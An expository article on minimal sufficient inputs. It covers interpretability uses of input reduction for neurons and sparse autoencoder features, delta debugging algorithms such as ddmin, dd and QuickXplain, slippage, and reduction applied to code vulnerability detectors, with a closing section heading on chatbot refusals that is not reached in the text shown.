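# Minimal sufficient inputs as evidence about what a model component computes

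## What a minimal sufficient input is and what it is meant to show

A minimal sufficient input is what remains of an input after someone removes everything that isn't needed to produce a particular behaviour. Programmers have long used such inputs to find bugs. If a web page crashes a browser, and a single line of that page also crashes it, the other lines are probably irrelevant. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, use minimal sufficient inputs to infer what one part of a network computes. They cut an input down until that part only just responds, then examine what is left.

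Suppose a neuron in a language model fires on one word in a text of about 1,000 tokens. A researcher deletes more and more of the text, and with five tokens left the neuron still fires. This shows only that those five tokens, with nothing around them, are enough to make the neuron fire. The same tokens may have made it fire in the long text, or the neuron may exist to detect them, but the deletions don't show either.

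### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers coming in, applies a fixed function, and outputs a single number, called its activation. A neuron has one activation for every token in the text, and it "fires" on a token when that activation is high.

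Most language models learn by predicting the next token, so their designers block later tokens from influencing earlier ones. The activation at a given token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses this to save work. It picks the pivot token, where the neuron's activation is highest, and discards the sentences after it without changing that activation, so only the text before the pivot needs searching.

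Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also study sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity at each token as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and its activation is the amount of it in the sum. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used sets of about 16,000 features per layer for a small Google model. "Component" covers neurons, features and any other part of a model whose output researchers can measure.

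The five-token story is close to real practice. In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues reduced texts of 1,024 tokens for every neuron in a six-layer model. They kept the pivot, discarded the rest, and put tokens back to the left of the pivot one at a time until the activation there reached at least half its value in the full text. This is truncation, so the result is always an unbroken stretch that ends at the pivot. Such a stretch can leave out earlier tokens that also affect the activation. For one neuron in layer 4, all five tokens of "category: reptiles" matter, but the activation also jumps when the token "idae" appears further back, at no fixed distance. That token ends "Gekkonidae", the scientific name for geckos. Anyone who saw only the five tokens would think the neuron responds to a category label and miss its response to the names of animal families.

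### The test, and what counts as minimal

U is the set of elements that make up the input, such as its tokens, and S is the subset that the researcher keeps. The test p gives p(S) = 1 if the component still responds when only S is left, and p(S) = 0 if it does not. The full input passes by construction, so p(U) = 1. The empty input should fail, and it is best to check this first. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens otherwise, using a classifier that recognises networks without loops. A single node has no loops, so it is "sufficient" for every loop-free network, and finding it teaches the researcher nothing about the classifier.

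S is *sufficient alone* if p(S) = 1. For example, if a component responds to praise and the text is "great film", the word "great" is sufficient alone.

S is *sufficient in any context* if the component passes the test whatever the rest of the input contains. Here "great" fails, because "not great" contains it. Weinbauer and colleagues use this pair of phrases and add that where one text can sit inside a longer one, even the complete input may not meet this stricter condition. In SST-2, a collection of film-review phrases labelled positive or negative, 21% of the 66,973 items occur inside another item with the opposite label, though the figure is inflated because the collection includes fragments of its own sentences. Inputs of a fixed size, such as images at a set resolution, don't have this problem, because keeping the whole input leaves nothing to vary.

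Researchers usually check only the weaker condition. In *What made you do this?* (2018), for example, Carter, Mueller and colleagues look for features whose values suffice for a classifier's decision even if all other features are missing.

A test is *monotone* if, whenever a set passes, every set containing it also passes. A component that responds whenever a text contains both "New" and "York" gives a monotone test, because adding words can't undo the response. The praise component doesn't give a monotone test, because {great} passes and {not, great} fails. A test that is monotone on one input may not be monotone on others. The praise component's test is monotone on the subsets of "great film", because neither word interferes with the other, but not on the subsets of a text that contains both "not" and "great".

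The literature uses "minimal" in three senses. A passing set is *1-minimal* if removing any single element makes it fail. {New, York} is 1-minimal for the component just described. A passing set is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it passes, including subsets that drop several elements at once. It is *smallest* if no passing set in the whole input has fewer elements. Suppose a component responds to "New" together with "York", or to "Manhattan" alone, and the text contains all three words. Then {New, York} is subset-minimal, but the smallest passing set is {Manhattan}.

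Most methods settle for 1-minimality because stronger guarantees take many more tests. According to Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a paper on crashing programs that describes the reduction algorithm ddmin, checking a set of k elements takes k tests for 1-minimality and 2^k − 2 for subset-minimality. For five tokens, that is 5 tests or 30. Finding the smallest set with certainty requires trying the subsets of the original input, and a text of 1,024 tokens has more than 10^308 of them.

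If p is monotone, a set is subset-minimal exactly when it is 1-minimal, so testing single deletions is enough. Every subset-minimal set is 1-minimal because dropping one element leaves a proper subset. Conversely, let S be 1-minimal and suppose that some proper subset S′ passes. S has at least one element i that S′ lacks, so S′ lies inside S \ {i}. By monotonicity, S \ {i} also passes, which contradicts the 1-minimality of S. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use the same step to show when deleting elements one at a time must end in a subset-minimal explanation.

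When a test is not monotone, a set can be 1-minimal even though a smaller subset passes. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (Marques-Silva and Janota, 2014) gives the example of a test that a set passes if it has an odd number of elements. A set of three is 1-minimal under this test because removing any one element makes it fail, yet any single element passes. A more natural example in English is the phrase "never not funny", given to the praise component. The full phrase is praise, and so is "funny" alone, but "not funny", "never funny" and "never not" are not. A program that tries deleting one word at a time therefore stops immediately and reports that all three words are needed.

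Bassan, Huang and Katz discuss a popular relaxation of sufficiency, in which the kept part of the input has to preserve a model's prediction only with some chosen probability while the rest varies. For a single prediction, keeping more of the input can lower that probability. Because of this lack of monotonicity, no polynomial-time method can find even a subset-minimal set unless P equals NP, including for models as simple as decision trees.

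A monotone test can still have more than one minimal sufficient input. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, gives an example that amounts to five statements: B is true; if B then A; if B then C; A is false; C is false. A set of statements passes the test if it contains a contradiction. Adding statements can't remove a contradiction, so the test is monotone. Yet two subset-minimal sets pass. One contains "B is true", "if B then A" and "A is false", and the other contains "B is true", "if B then C" and "C is false". The order of deletion decides which one a program reports. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list a working assumption of the methods descended from ddmin that would rule this out, namely that if two sets pass, their overlap passes too. They warn that such assumptions may not hold in practice.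 This one fails in Rodler's example because the overlap is only the statement that B is true, which contains no contradiction.

### Units, replacement values and thresholds

Computing p(S) requires first choosing what the elements are, what replaces the removed ones, and how large a response must be to count. Changing any of these choices can change the result.

The units may be characters, tokens, words, lines or image patches. Zeller points out that the same web page can be divided equally well into characters, tags or lines. The rules about which combinations of units are allowed matter as much as the choice of units. If a component depends on the pivot and on one token 100 places earlier, free deletion can reduce the text to those two tokens, while truncation has to keep all 101, leaving the reader to guess which ones matter. Most language-model methods also keep the pivot in every reduced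 text, because without it there is nowhere to measure. Rodler calls such a permanently kept part the background. With the pivot as background, the check on the empty input becomes a check on the pivot alone. If the pivot alone passes, the search for context stops, because the component may be responding to a single word.

The replacement value is what is put in place of a removed element. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort existing methods by this choice in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*. Some methods use one fixed value, such as a grey pixel or a mask token. Others sample values from a distribution and require the prediction to usually stay the same. The strictest require it to stay the same for every possible replacement within some range. If that range is unlimited, the remaining elements must be sufficient in any context. With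 text, elements can also simply be deleted, which moves the remaining words next to each other.

None of these ways of removing part of an input is neutral. Deleting "not" from "not funny" produces praise, replacing it with a sampled "hardly" probably preserves the criticism, and replacing it with a padding token has an effect that is hard to predict. Bassan, Eliav and Gur also stress that a mixture of kept and substituted values may resemble nothing in the model's training data, in which case the model's response is a poor guide to whether the kept part is sufficient. Methods that search for the smallest set may make this worse, because they try many such mixtures and keep whatever passes the sufficiency test.

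Foote and colleagues chose a threshold of one half empirically, so a reduced text passes even if the discarded text accounts for up to half of the activation. "Half" can be ambiguous, because it could mean half the peak activation or the midpoint between the peak and the average. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose activation, measured before the neuron applies its fixed function, averages −2.0 and peaks between 3.5 and 3.9. For a peak of 3.6, half the peak is 1.8 and the midpoint is 0.8, so a fragment that scores 1.2 meets only the second threshold.

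### What a passing fragment supports

Three claims about the neuron's five tokens, S, are often confused: that S alone is enough to activate the neuron, that S causes the activation in the full text, and that the neuron's function is to detect S. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the next.

Showing that S is sufficient by itself takes little more than the test, a failing result for the empty input, and a record of the units, the replacement value and the threshold. Repeating the test with a second replacement value takes little extra work and helps rule out a result that depends on the first value.

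Showing that S alone activates a component does not show that S causes the activation in the full text. For example, an invented component could have an activation of 4 if the text contains "New" and "York", 3 if it contains "Manhattan", and the larger number, 4, if it contains all three words. Given a text with all three, a search for the smallest sufficient input returns "Manhattan", because that word alone gives 3, which is above the half-way mark, and no smaller set of words passes. But "Manhattan" contributed nothing to the activation in the full text, since deleting it leaves the activation at 4.

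The extra evidence needed here is therefore removal from the full input: take S out, leave everything else in place, and see whether the activation drops. Bassan, Huang and Katz call a set whose alteration can change the prediction a contrastive reason, and treat it as the counterpart of a sufficient one. Removal has blind spots of its own, though, and so does keeping. Three kinds of dependence cause most of the difficulty:

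- Interaction: "York" raises the activation only if "New" stands before it.
- Redundancy: a text mentions both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower", and either would be enough to set off a component that responds to the city.
- Nonmonotonic dependence: "great" switches a component on, and adding "not" switches it off again.

When an input is redundant, deleting either "Paris" or "the Eiffel Tower" alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Carter and colleagues' method partly remedies this by collecting passing sets that share no elements, one after another, until the remainder of the input fails. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) sets out this procedure formally. It would find both mentions of the city, but only one of the two contradictions among Rodler's five statements. Both contradictions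 include the statement that B is true, so once the first set is removed, the remaining two statements are consistent and the search ends.

When the component responds to an interaction between words, removing "York" makes the activation collapse, but this doesn't show that "York" produces the activation by itself. Nonmonotonic dependence, where adding text can switch the component off, is probably the hardest of the three cases for anyone inferring a function from the surviving text. That text contains what switches the component on but not what would switch it off, either because the original text never contained it or because the reduction removed it. A researcher can find some of what switches the component off by putting the discarded parts back in various combinations and checking whether the activation drops. Finding the rest requires testing new text or examining the computation itself.

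The claim about function goes further still, because it covers inputs that nobody has reduced. One fragment from one text cannot establish it, and fragments from several texts may suggest different functions. Foote and colleagues show a neuron that responds to a Dutch phrase, an English phrase like "a fun, over the top", and a Swedish phrase, with no visible connection between them. Reducing only one text would have given a simple but wrong account of what the neuron does.

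At a minimum, then, the component has to fire on new inputs that fit the proposed description and not fire on inputs that nearly fit. Liu and colleagues score this by having a language model write prompts that should activate a feature according to the current description, and similar prompts that should not. If A is the share of the first group on which the feature fires, and B is the share of the second group on which it doesn't, the score is 2AB/(A + B), which is low whenever either share is low. If a description is so narrow that the feature fires on every prompt in both groups, then A = 1, B = 0 and the score is 0. A minimal sufficient input cannot provide the evidence that B measures, because every reduction starts from an input on which the component fired.

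Labels are sometimes wrong because no one ran such checks. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reports a feature whose automatic label looked somewhat inaccurate when compared with its strongest activations, which seemed to be on verbs that take a body part as an argument.

A complete account of what activates a component doesn't describe how the component then affects the model's output. To measure that effect, Liu and colleagues intervened on features and recorded which next words became more likely. They then used a language model and their own review to compare the input and output descriptions of 215 features for which both were well supported. The meanings differed in 70.7% of cases. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst",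 a link that nobody has explained. "Tourism detector" is a fair name for what activates the first feature, but if function means the part a feature plays in producing text, the name describes only half of that function.

The most direct evidence comes from the weights, the stored numbers by which each unit multiplies its inputs. For example, the neuron with an average activation of −2.0 has high activations on verbs of speech, such as "announced" and "whispered", and its most negative activations are mostly on "is" and "are". Reducing the inputs that produce its strongest positive activations would reveal the speech verbs but miss "is" and "are". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* instead analyzes the neuron weight by weight. This is feasible partly because the model was trained to have few nonzero weights. In an ordinary language model, each neuron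 has thousands of them, and people reduce inputs largely to avoid having to read them.

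## A browser crash reduced to one HTML tag

Programmers reduce inputs for much the same reason. Nobody can read all of a browser's code each time it crashes, so programmers first find which part of the web page triggers the crash. In July 1999, the makers of Mozilla, the open-source browser behind Netscape 6, had more than 370 bug reports that still needed this work, and they asked volunteers to cut the pages down by hand.

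Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated the reduction. A user had reported that Mozilla crashed the second time they printed its bug-search page to a file with two margins set to .50. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded such a session, which contained 95 mouse movements, clicks and key presses. Their program replayed subsets of these actions and checked each time whether the browser crashed within a few seconds. After 82 runs, only three actions remained: pressing Alt+P to open the print dialog, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The margins and the file name made no difference.

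The page itself had 896 lines. Another 57 runs reduced it to one:

`<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`

The 139 runs took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. A further 26 tests on the characters of that line left only `<SELECT>`, the tag that puts a list of choices on a page. In the earlier conference version, *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, Hildebrandt and Zeller did this last step by hand. The new bug report could simply read "Printing `<SELECT>` crashes the browser."

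The original page contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and the program returned only one of them. This is redundancy as defined above. If any such tag is enough, the browser would still have crashed with only the "priority" line deleted from the full page. That line remained because of the order in which the program deleted the others.

### How ddmin works

The program used an algorithm called ddmin, short for minimizing delta debugging. Here, a reduced input passes the test if it still causes the crash. Papers on debugging call a crash a failed test, so referring to crashes directly avoids confusion. A test can also be unresolved, for example when a fragment of a C program doesn't compile and so never reaches the faulty code. ddmin treats an unresolved test like one without a crash.

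The algorithm starts from an input that crashes the program and sets n, the number of chunks, to 2.

1. Split the current input into n chunks of about equal size.
2. Test each chunk alone. If one crashes the program, throw away everything else and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. Otherwise test each complement, which is the current input without one of the chunks. If one crashes the program, throw away the missing chunk and return to step 1 with n − 1 chunks, or 2 if that is larger. The remaining chunks keep their size.
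4. Otherwise double n, or use one chunk per element if doubling would exceed that, and return to step 1.
5. Stop when every chunk is a single element and neither step 2 nor step 3 finds a crash.

A small chunk of the input rarely crashes the browser on its own, but when one does, everything else can be discarded at once. A chunk's complement, which is the input without that chunk, is more likely to crash the browser because it resembles the original, but keeping it shrinks the input less.

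In an invented example, an eight-line file crashes a program whenever lines 3 and 8 are both present. The steps ddmin takes are shown below, without repeats of earlier tests.

| Test | Lines kept | Crash? | What ddmin does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234; 5678 | No | Splits into four chunks |
| 3–6 | 12; 34; 56; 78 | No | Tries complements |
| 7 | 345678 | Yes | Discards 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3478 | Yes | Discards 5 and 6, then splits down to single lines |
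| 9–12 | 3; 4; 7; 8 | No | Tries complements |
| 13 | 478 | No | Keeps 3 |
| 14 | 378 | Yes | Discards 4 |
| 15 | 38 | Yes | Discards 7 |

ddmin has already tested lines 3 and 8 separately, so it stops. Deleting one line at a time would have taken only eight tests here. ddmin needs fewer tests when the input is long and little of it matters. On the Mozilla page, one-at-a-time deletion needs at least 896 tests, while ddmin needs 57.

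### What ddmin guarantees and what it costs

The result is always 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining element makes the crash disappear. ddmin tests each of these removals before it stops. The guarantee requires a test that gives the same result every time, but it doesn't require monotonicity.

ddmin can also do better than 1-minimality. "Never not funny" defeats a program that deletes one word at a time, but ddmin tests chunks alone as well, so it tries "funny" and finds that this one word is enough.

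ddmin doesn't always do so well. Zeller and Hildebrandt also used it to reduce a 755-character program that crashed GCC, a widely used C compiler. It stopped at 77 characters, which made up one function named `t` with an endless loop followed by the statement `return z[n];`.

The 77-character program is 1-minimal, since removing any one character makes the crash disappear, but it is not subset-minimal. Zeller's lecture slides *Simplifying Test Cases* give a version that still triggers the crash without the parameter name `n` and `return z[n];`. Reaching that version requires deleting the whole return statement at once, because half a return statement is a syntax error.

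The number of tests ddmin needs varies greatly. It needs the fewest when a single element causes the crash whatever surrounds it. One half of the input then always crashes the browser, so ddmin needs at most two tests per halving, or about 2 log₂ N for an input of N elements. For 896 lines, that is about 20 tests. The Mozilla run took 57, so at least one piece that contained the surviving line can't have crashed the browser.

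In the worst case, no test crashes the browser until the chunks are single elements. Reaching that point takes 2N + N + N/2 + …, or about 4N tests. After that, only the last complement in each round crashes the browser, so ddmin tests every chunk and every complement to remove one element. That adds 2(N − 1) + 2(N − 2) + … + 2 = N² − N tests, for a total of N² + 3N. For 896 lines, the total would be about 805,000.

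ddmin can be slow on real cases too, especially when much of the input matters. FLEX, a tool for programmers, crashed on any sequence of 2,121 or more characters without a line break or a null character. ddmin reduced a million random characters to 2,122 in 494 tests. It then needed more than 10,000 tests to remove one more character and confirm that it could remove no others.

### When the assumptions fail

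ddmin assumes that the program doesn't crash on the empty input. If the program crashes on everything, the first half of the file always crashes, and ddmin ends with the first element of the file, which has nothing to do with the fault.

Three other assumptions (monotony, unambiguity and consistency) come from an older algorithm, which Zeller described in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?* for finding which of many code changes broke a program. That algorithm needed all three to guarantee a minimal set. ddmin can return a 1-minimal input without them, but whether they hold affects what that input means and how long it takes to find.

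Zeller uses **monotony** to mean monotonicity, except that he allows the larger set to be unresolved. Zeller and Hildebrandt give an example where this fails. A program crashes when an HTML tag opens and never closes, so the input `<A></A><B>` crashes it because of `<B>`. But ddmin may split the input into `<A>` and `</A><B>`, find that `<A>` alone crashes the program, and return `<A>`. In the original input, `<A>` was harmless because `</A>` closed it.

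This is a serious error for anyone who wants to know the cause. Putting discarded parts back could reveal it, but Zeller and Hildebrandt point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially. They suggest using knowledge of the input format or a more exact test instead.

If the possible suppressors are known, however, ddmin can search for them. The GCC crash occurred only with optimization switched on, and GCC had 31 options that modify optimization. Applying all 31 prevented the crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt reversed the test so that ddmin looked for a small set of options that still prevented it. It found `-ffast-math` in seven tests. They removed that option, searched again, and found `-fforce-addr` in another seven. The remaining 29 options together didn't prevent the crash, so the search ended.

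**Unambiguity** means that the failure has only one cause. It is close to the assumption about overlapping sets that Tao and Xue list. The Mozilla page violates it because two different lines with a `<SELECT>` tag don't overlap. The algorithm then reports only one cause. Zeller advises dealing with that one and running the search again, which is sensible for someone fixing bugs one by one but less helpful to someone who wants to know everything a component responds to.

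**Consistency** means that every subset gives a clear answer. When some subsets don't, ddmin needs more tests. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) searched 8,721 edits for the change that had broken a new version of GDB, a debugging tool. Most combinations of edits didn't produce a working program, and ddmin needed 470 tests. Keeping edits to the same files and directories together reduced this to 289, and also grouping them by function reduced it to 97.

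### Isolating a difference

A minimal input shows what is enough to cause a crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt's companion algorithm, dd, searches for a small change that makes a harmless input cause a crash.

The dd algorithm keeps two inputs, a harmless one that starts empty and a crashing one that starts as the full file. The harmless input is always contained in the crashing one. At each step, dd divides the difference between them into chunks and either adds a chunk to the harmless input or removes one from the crashing input. The result replaces the crashing input if it crashes, or the harmless input if it is harmless, so the difference shrinks. If every test is unresolved, dd makes the chunks smaller, as ddmin does.

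When every test either passes or fails, dd can halve the gap with each one, so it needs about log₂ N tests and always ends with a difference of one element. On the eight-line file, it can test lines 1–4, then 1–6, then 1–7. None of these inputs crashes the browser, so after three tests only line 8 remains in the gap.

On the Mozilla line, dd took seven tests and ddmin took 26. dd ended with a harmless input, `SELECT NAty" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`, and a crashing input that was the same except for a `<` at the front, which turns ordinary text into a tag. On the GCC program, dd took 59 tests and found a difference of two characters, `i+`, in the statement `i=i+j+1`. This pointed to the way the compiler handled that expression on the following line.

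A difference between two inputs can be better evidence of cause than a minimal input. A minimal input is known to crash the browser where an empty one doesn't, but those two inputs differ in every element. The two inputs dd produces differ in only one element, and only one of them crashes the browser. That element is therefore a cause in the ordinary sense that the crash would not have happened without it.

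UL, a small Unix program for underlining text, shows that a difference between two inputs can be much easier to interpret than a minimal input. When random files crashed UL, ddmin reduced them to 516 characters, all of which were necessary. For four of the files, dd found that 515 characters didn't crash UL and 516 did. The second result clearly suggests a limit on length. It doesn't show that the 516th character itself was special, though dd can't rule that out.

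The effect of the difference also depends on the lines that both inputs share. In the eight-line example, dd isolates line 8 as the line whose addition causes the crash. Line 3 is just as necessary, but it is in both inputs, so it isn't part of the difference. Someone who reads only the difference will miss the interaction between the two lines, whereas ddmin returns both.

### QuickXplain

Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, instead considers customers who configure a product, such as a car, and may make requests that can't all be met. The software should tell them which requests conflict. As with Rodler's contradictory statements, the test is monotone, and QuickXplain uses this property.

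It searches a set A and includes a second set, the background B, in every test. Rodler describes each call as follows.

1. If B has just grown and already passes the test, return nothing, because A isn't needed.
2. If A has only one element, return it.
3. Otherwise split A into two halves, A₁ and A₂. Search A₂ with all of A₁ added to the background, and call the result X₂.
4. Search A₁ with X₂ added to the background, call the result X₁, and return X₁ and X₂ together.

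On the eight-line file, it first tests lines 1–4, 1–6 and 1–7. None of these crashes the browser, so line 8 is necessary. Lines 1–6 with 8 crash it, so line 7 is not needed, and lines 1–4 with 8 also crash it, so lines 5 and 6 are not needed either. Line 8 alone doesn't crash it, and neither do lines 1, 2 and 8 together, so at least one of lines 3 and 4 is needed. Lines 1, 2, 3 and 8 crash it, so line 3 is needed and line 4 is not. Lines 3 and 8 crash it by themselves, so lines 1 and 2 are not needed. This takes nine tests, compared with 15 for ddmin.

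QuickXplain saves more tests over ddmin on long inputs. It splits a set only if the set contains something necessary, and each split leads to at most two tests. If k elements out of N are necessary, it makes at most about k log₂(N/k) + k splits, and so runs at most about 2k log₂(N/k) + 2k tests. For two necessary elements among 1,024, this bound is about 40 tests, while ddmin's worst case is over a million.

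That comparison unfairly favors QuickXplain, because ddmin can use monotonicity too. If a set doesn't cause a crash, none of its subsets will, so ddmin can skip them. With this shortcut, ddmin needs seven tests on the eight-line file, two fewer than QuickXplain. Cleve and Zeller state that the number of tests then grows at most linearly with the size of the input, provided that no test is unresolved.

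The more important difference is that when the test isn't monotone, QuickXplain's result still crashes the program but may not even be 1-minimal. Suppose a page has four lines: one opens a comment, the second is plain text, the third closes the comment, and the fourth is `<SELECT>`. Lines 1, 2 and 4 don't crash the browser, because the unclosed comment hides the tag, so QuickXplain keeps line 3 as necessary. It then discards lines 1 and 2 without testing line 3 again, and returns the end of a comment followed by `<SELECT>`. ddmin tests lines 3 and 4 together, then each of them alone, and returns `<SELECT>`.

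QuickXplain suits logical conflicts, where monotonicity holds by definition. If nobody knows whether the test is monotone, as is usual with a neuron, ddmin is safer. A user of QuickXplain can also repair its result with little extra work by trying again to delete each remaining element, and repeating this until no more can be deleted.

### Reducers that use structure or probabilities

Cutting a file into chunks by length ignores where its words and brackets begin and end, so it can work badly. In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) applied a variant of ddmin, byte by byte, to a 95.4 KiB program that crashes an old version of GCC. The algorithm ran 232,803 tests and stopped at 45,061 bytes. The result was 1-minimal, meaning that no single byte could be removed without losing the crash, but it was useless as an explanation.

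Structure-aware reducers delete whole units instead. Hierarchical delta debugging uses a grammar to turn the file into a tree, in which a function contains statements and a statement contains expressions. It runs ddmin on the branches near the root first, then works down, so it can delete an entire function before testing the statements inside it. Perses also uses a grammar, to keep the candidates syntactically valid. C-Reduce also rewrites the program to simplify it, using built-in knowledge of C and C++. All three waste fewer tests on files that don't compile, but someone has to supply the grammar or the knowledge of the language.

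Kumbhakern and Gopinath's tool infers the structure of a crashing file from the file itself. It inserts a space at various positions and checks whether the program still crashes, in which case the space is harmless. In C, a space between `trace` and the following bracket is harmless, but a space inside `trace` splits the name. The tool therefore treats positions where a space is harmless as boundaries between tokens. Because any insertion is harmless inside a comment, the tool also inserts a character that it expects to stop the crash, to detect positions where the space test is uninformative. To find brackets, it looks for pairs of tokens that it can add or remove together but not separately. It then runs hierarchical delta debugging on the inferred tree.

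On the GCC program, this produced a 151-byte output after 3,023 tests. The evaluation covered 125 files in 18 families of formats, and the tool found a usable separator in 75 of them, nearly all text. On those 75, its outputs were 83% smaller on average than the byte-by-byte outputs and took 37% fewer tests. Most of the benefit came from large files. For files below 1 KiB, the outputs were still 30% smaller but took 1.79 times as many tests.

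The inferred units depend on the failure as well as the language. In one JavaScript file, the path of a module that the program had to load remained a single token, while the title of a test, which did not affect the crash, was split into single characters.

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, get the input's structure from the task description. They give a language model the description and an example of a working reducer, and the model writes a ddmin-style program for that input format. They tried this on 200 faulty programs from 20 programming-contest tasks, where the median failing input was over 1 MB. The reducer shrank the input in 95% of cases, and the average reduction was 89.1%.

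Probabilistic delta debugging keeps the same units but changes how it chooses which to delete. It maintains an estimate of the probability that each element is necessary. If the elements are treated as independent and each has probability q, deleting a group of m succeeds with probability (1 − q)^m and removes m(1 − q)^m elements on average. With q = 0.1, this average is highest for a group of nine or ten. If deleting ten fails, at least one of them must be necessary, and the estimate for each rises from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.15. The next group will then tend to be smaller or to contain other elements. ddmin, by contrast, follows the same schedule of splits regardless of the evidence from failed deletions.

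This updating rule assumes that a necessary element stays necessary. If a deletion failed only because it removed one bracket of a pair, the rule still raises the estimates for everything in the group. Tao and Xue's method deals with a related problem. It estimates from earlier tests how far monotonicity holds and uses that estimate to decide which tests to skip.

### Slippage

Reduction can start with one bug and end with another, which programmers call slippage. It happens because the test usually checks whether the program crashes, and a program with several bugs can crash in several ways. If a smaller input triggers a second bug, the reducer keeps that input and may delete whatever triggered the first.

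Zeller and Hildebrandt measured the effect with files of random characters. One file of 1,000 characters crashed NROFF, a program that formats documents, and ddmin reduced it to two characters. But those two characters triggered a different failure from the original file. Zeller and Hildebrandt then repeated the reduction, counting a crash only if its backtrace (the point where the program crashed and the chain of functions that led there) matched the original. They treated crashes with other backtraces as unresolved. This time ddmin stopped at 60 characters.

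With the stricter test, the result for FLEX grew from 2,121 characters to 6,749. Three of the six programs gave the same sizes with either test, so slippage isn't inevitable. But without the stricter test, the output doesn't show which programs it occurred in. For example, the two characters that crash NROFF look like a particularly successful reduction.

The Mozilla test counted any crash as the reported failure. The user had reported a crash on the second attempt to print to the same file, but the reduced version crashes on the first. The second attempt may never have been necessary, or the reduced version may trigger a different bug, and the published test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

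The standard remedy is to match the backtrace. Most of Kumbhakern and Gopinath's more recent tests do something similar, accepting a reduced file only if it reproduces a recorded detail of the failure, such as the error message or the functions involved. But a test can be too strict. If it compares the program's entire memory, nearly all of the original input becomes necessary, because only the complete input produces exactly the same state. The stricter test is also slower. Reducing the NROFF file took 3,547 tests instead of 55.

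An activation threshold is a loose test in this sense because it only tests whether a neuron still responds strongly enough, not whether it responds for the same reason. For example, the invented component that responds to "New York" and to "Manhattan" can stay above the threshold even when the reason for its response has changed.

### Why a programmer can trust the result more

After the reduction, a programmer can read the code that prints `<SELECT>` tags, correct it, and print the original 896-line page again. Cleve and Zeller regard this run as proof that the error caused the failure. It also exposes most of the mistakes described above, because the browser will still crash on the original page if the reduction switched to a different bug or found only one of several causes.

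Work on automatic repair gives some idea of how useful a small input is when such a check exists. Yang and colleagues asked language models to correct faulty programs, and counted a bug as fixed only if the new program passed every test for the task. Giving the models the reduced failing input instead of the full one raised the share of bugs fixed within ten attempts by up to 53.8%. Compared with giving no failing input, the gain was 17.6%.

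Reading the code can also show that a conclusion holds for only one input. Cleve and Zeller ran ddmin on the steps of a short program that computes the sum and product of the whole numbers in a range. For the range 0 to 5, ddmin removed the step that initially sets the product to 1. This was correct, because multiplying by 0 gives 0 whatever the starting value. But the program needs that step for the range 1 to 5. This is obvious from the code, but reducing the same run further would not reveal it.

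People who run ddmin on neural networks can test each reduced input, but they rarely have readable code to explain the result. They also have no specification of what a given neuron should respond to, so there is no error to correct and no repaired version to try on the original text. They can switch the neuron off and run the text again, but that measures the neuron's effect on the model's output, not what it detects.

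## Delta debugging applied to code models and to chatbot refusals

Delta debugging needs only an input and a yes-or-no test, so it works on neural networks as well as browsers. The researcher chooses one of the network's predictions and tests whether a reduced input still produces it, rather than whether the input still causes a crash.

A fragment that passes the test is weaker evidence here than it was with the browser. Browsers handle most pages without crashing, so a fragment that crashes one is unusual. A two-label classifier must give every input one of its labels, so a fragment may keep its label only because the classifier has to choose one. A prediction also comes without a backtrace, so it is hard to detect slippage, where a fragment keeps the label for a different reason than the original input did.

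### Detectors that flag code without the bug

An early application avoided part of this difficulty by using a task where the right reason is known. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), Suneja, Zheng and colleagues studied networks that label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or healthy. Their data recorded where each bug was, so they could reduce a function and then check whether the bug was still in it.

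They trained three kinds of network, which treat code as an image, a sequence or a graph. They trained each kind separately on three collections: s-bAbI, about 475,000 generated functions whose only bug is writing past the end of a block of memory; Juliet, 118,000 functions from an artificial test suite; and 6,728 functions from real projects such as OpenSSL. They then ran ddmin on every vulnerable test function that a detector had correctly flagged. A reduced function passed if it compiled, if the detector still flagged it, and if it contained either the original bug or no bug at all. Without the last condition, the reduction could have introduced a new bug that the detector correctly flagged.

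One Juliet function copies 11 characters into a space for 10. The 1-minimal version still sets up both blocks of memory and has a loop, but it lacks the line that copies the characters, so nothing can overflow. The detector still classified this version as vulnerable.

The reduced functions often no longer contained the bug. On s-bAbI, the graph network flagged 99.7% of the vulnerable functions, but only 62.7% were flagged and still contained the bug after reduction. The bug was therefore missing from 37% of the reduced functions. Across the three networks, this share was 37–39% on s-bAbI, about 23% on Juliet and 13–16% on the real code. The lower figures for real code are not very reassuring, because those detectors labeled only 57–60% of functions correctly.

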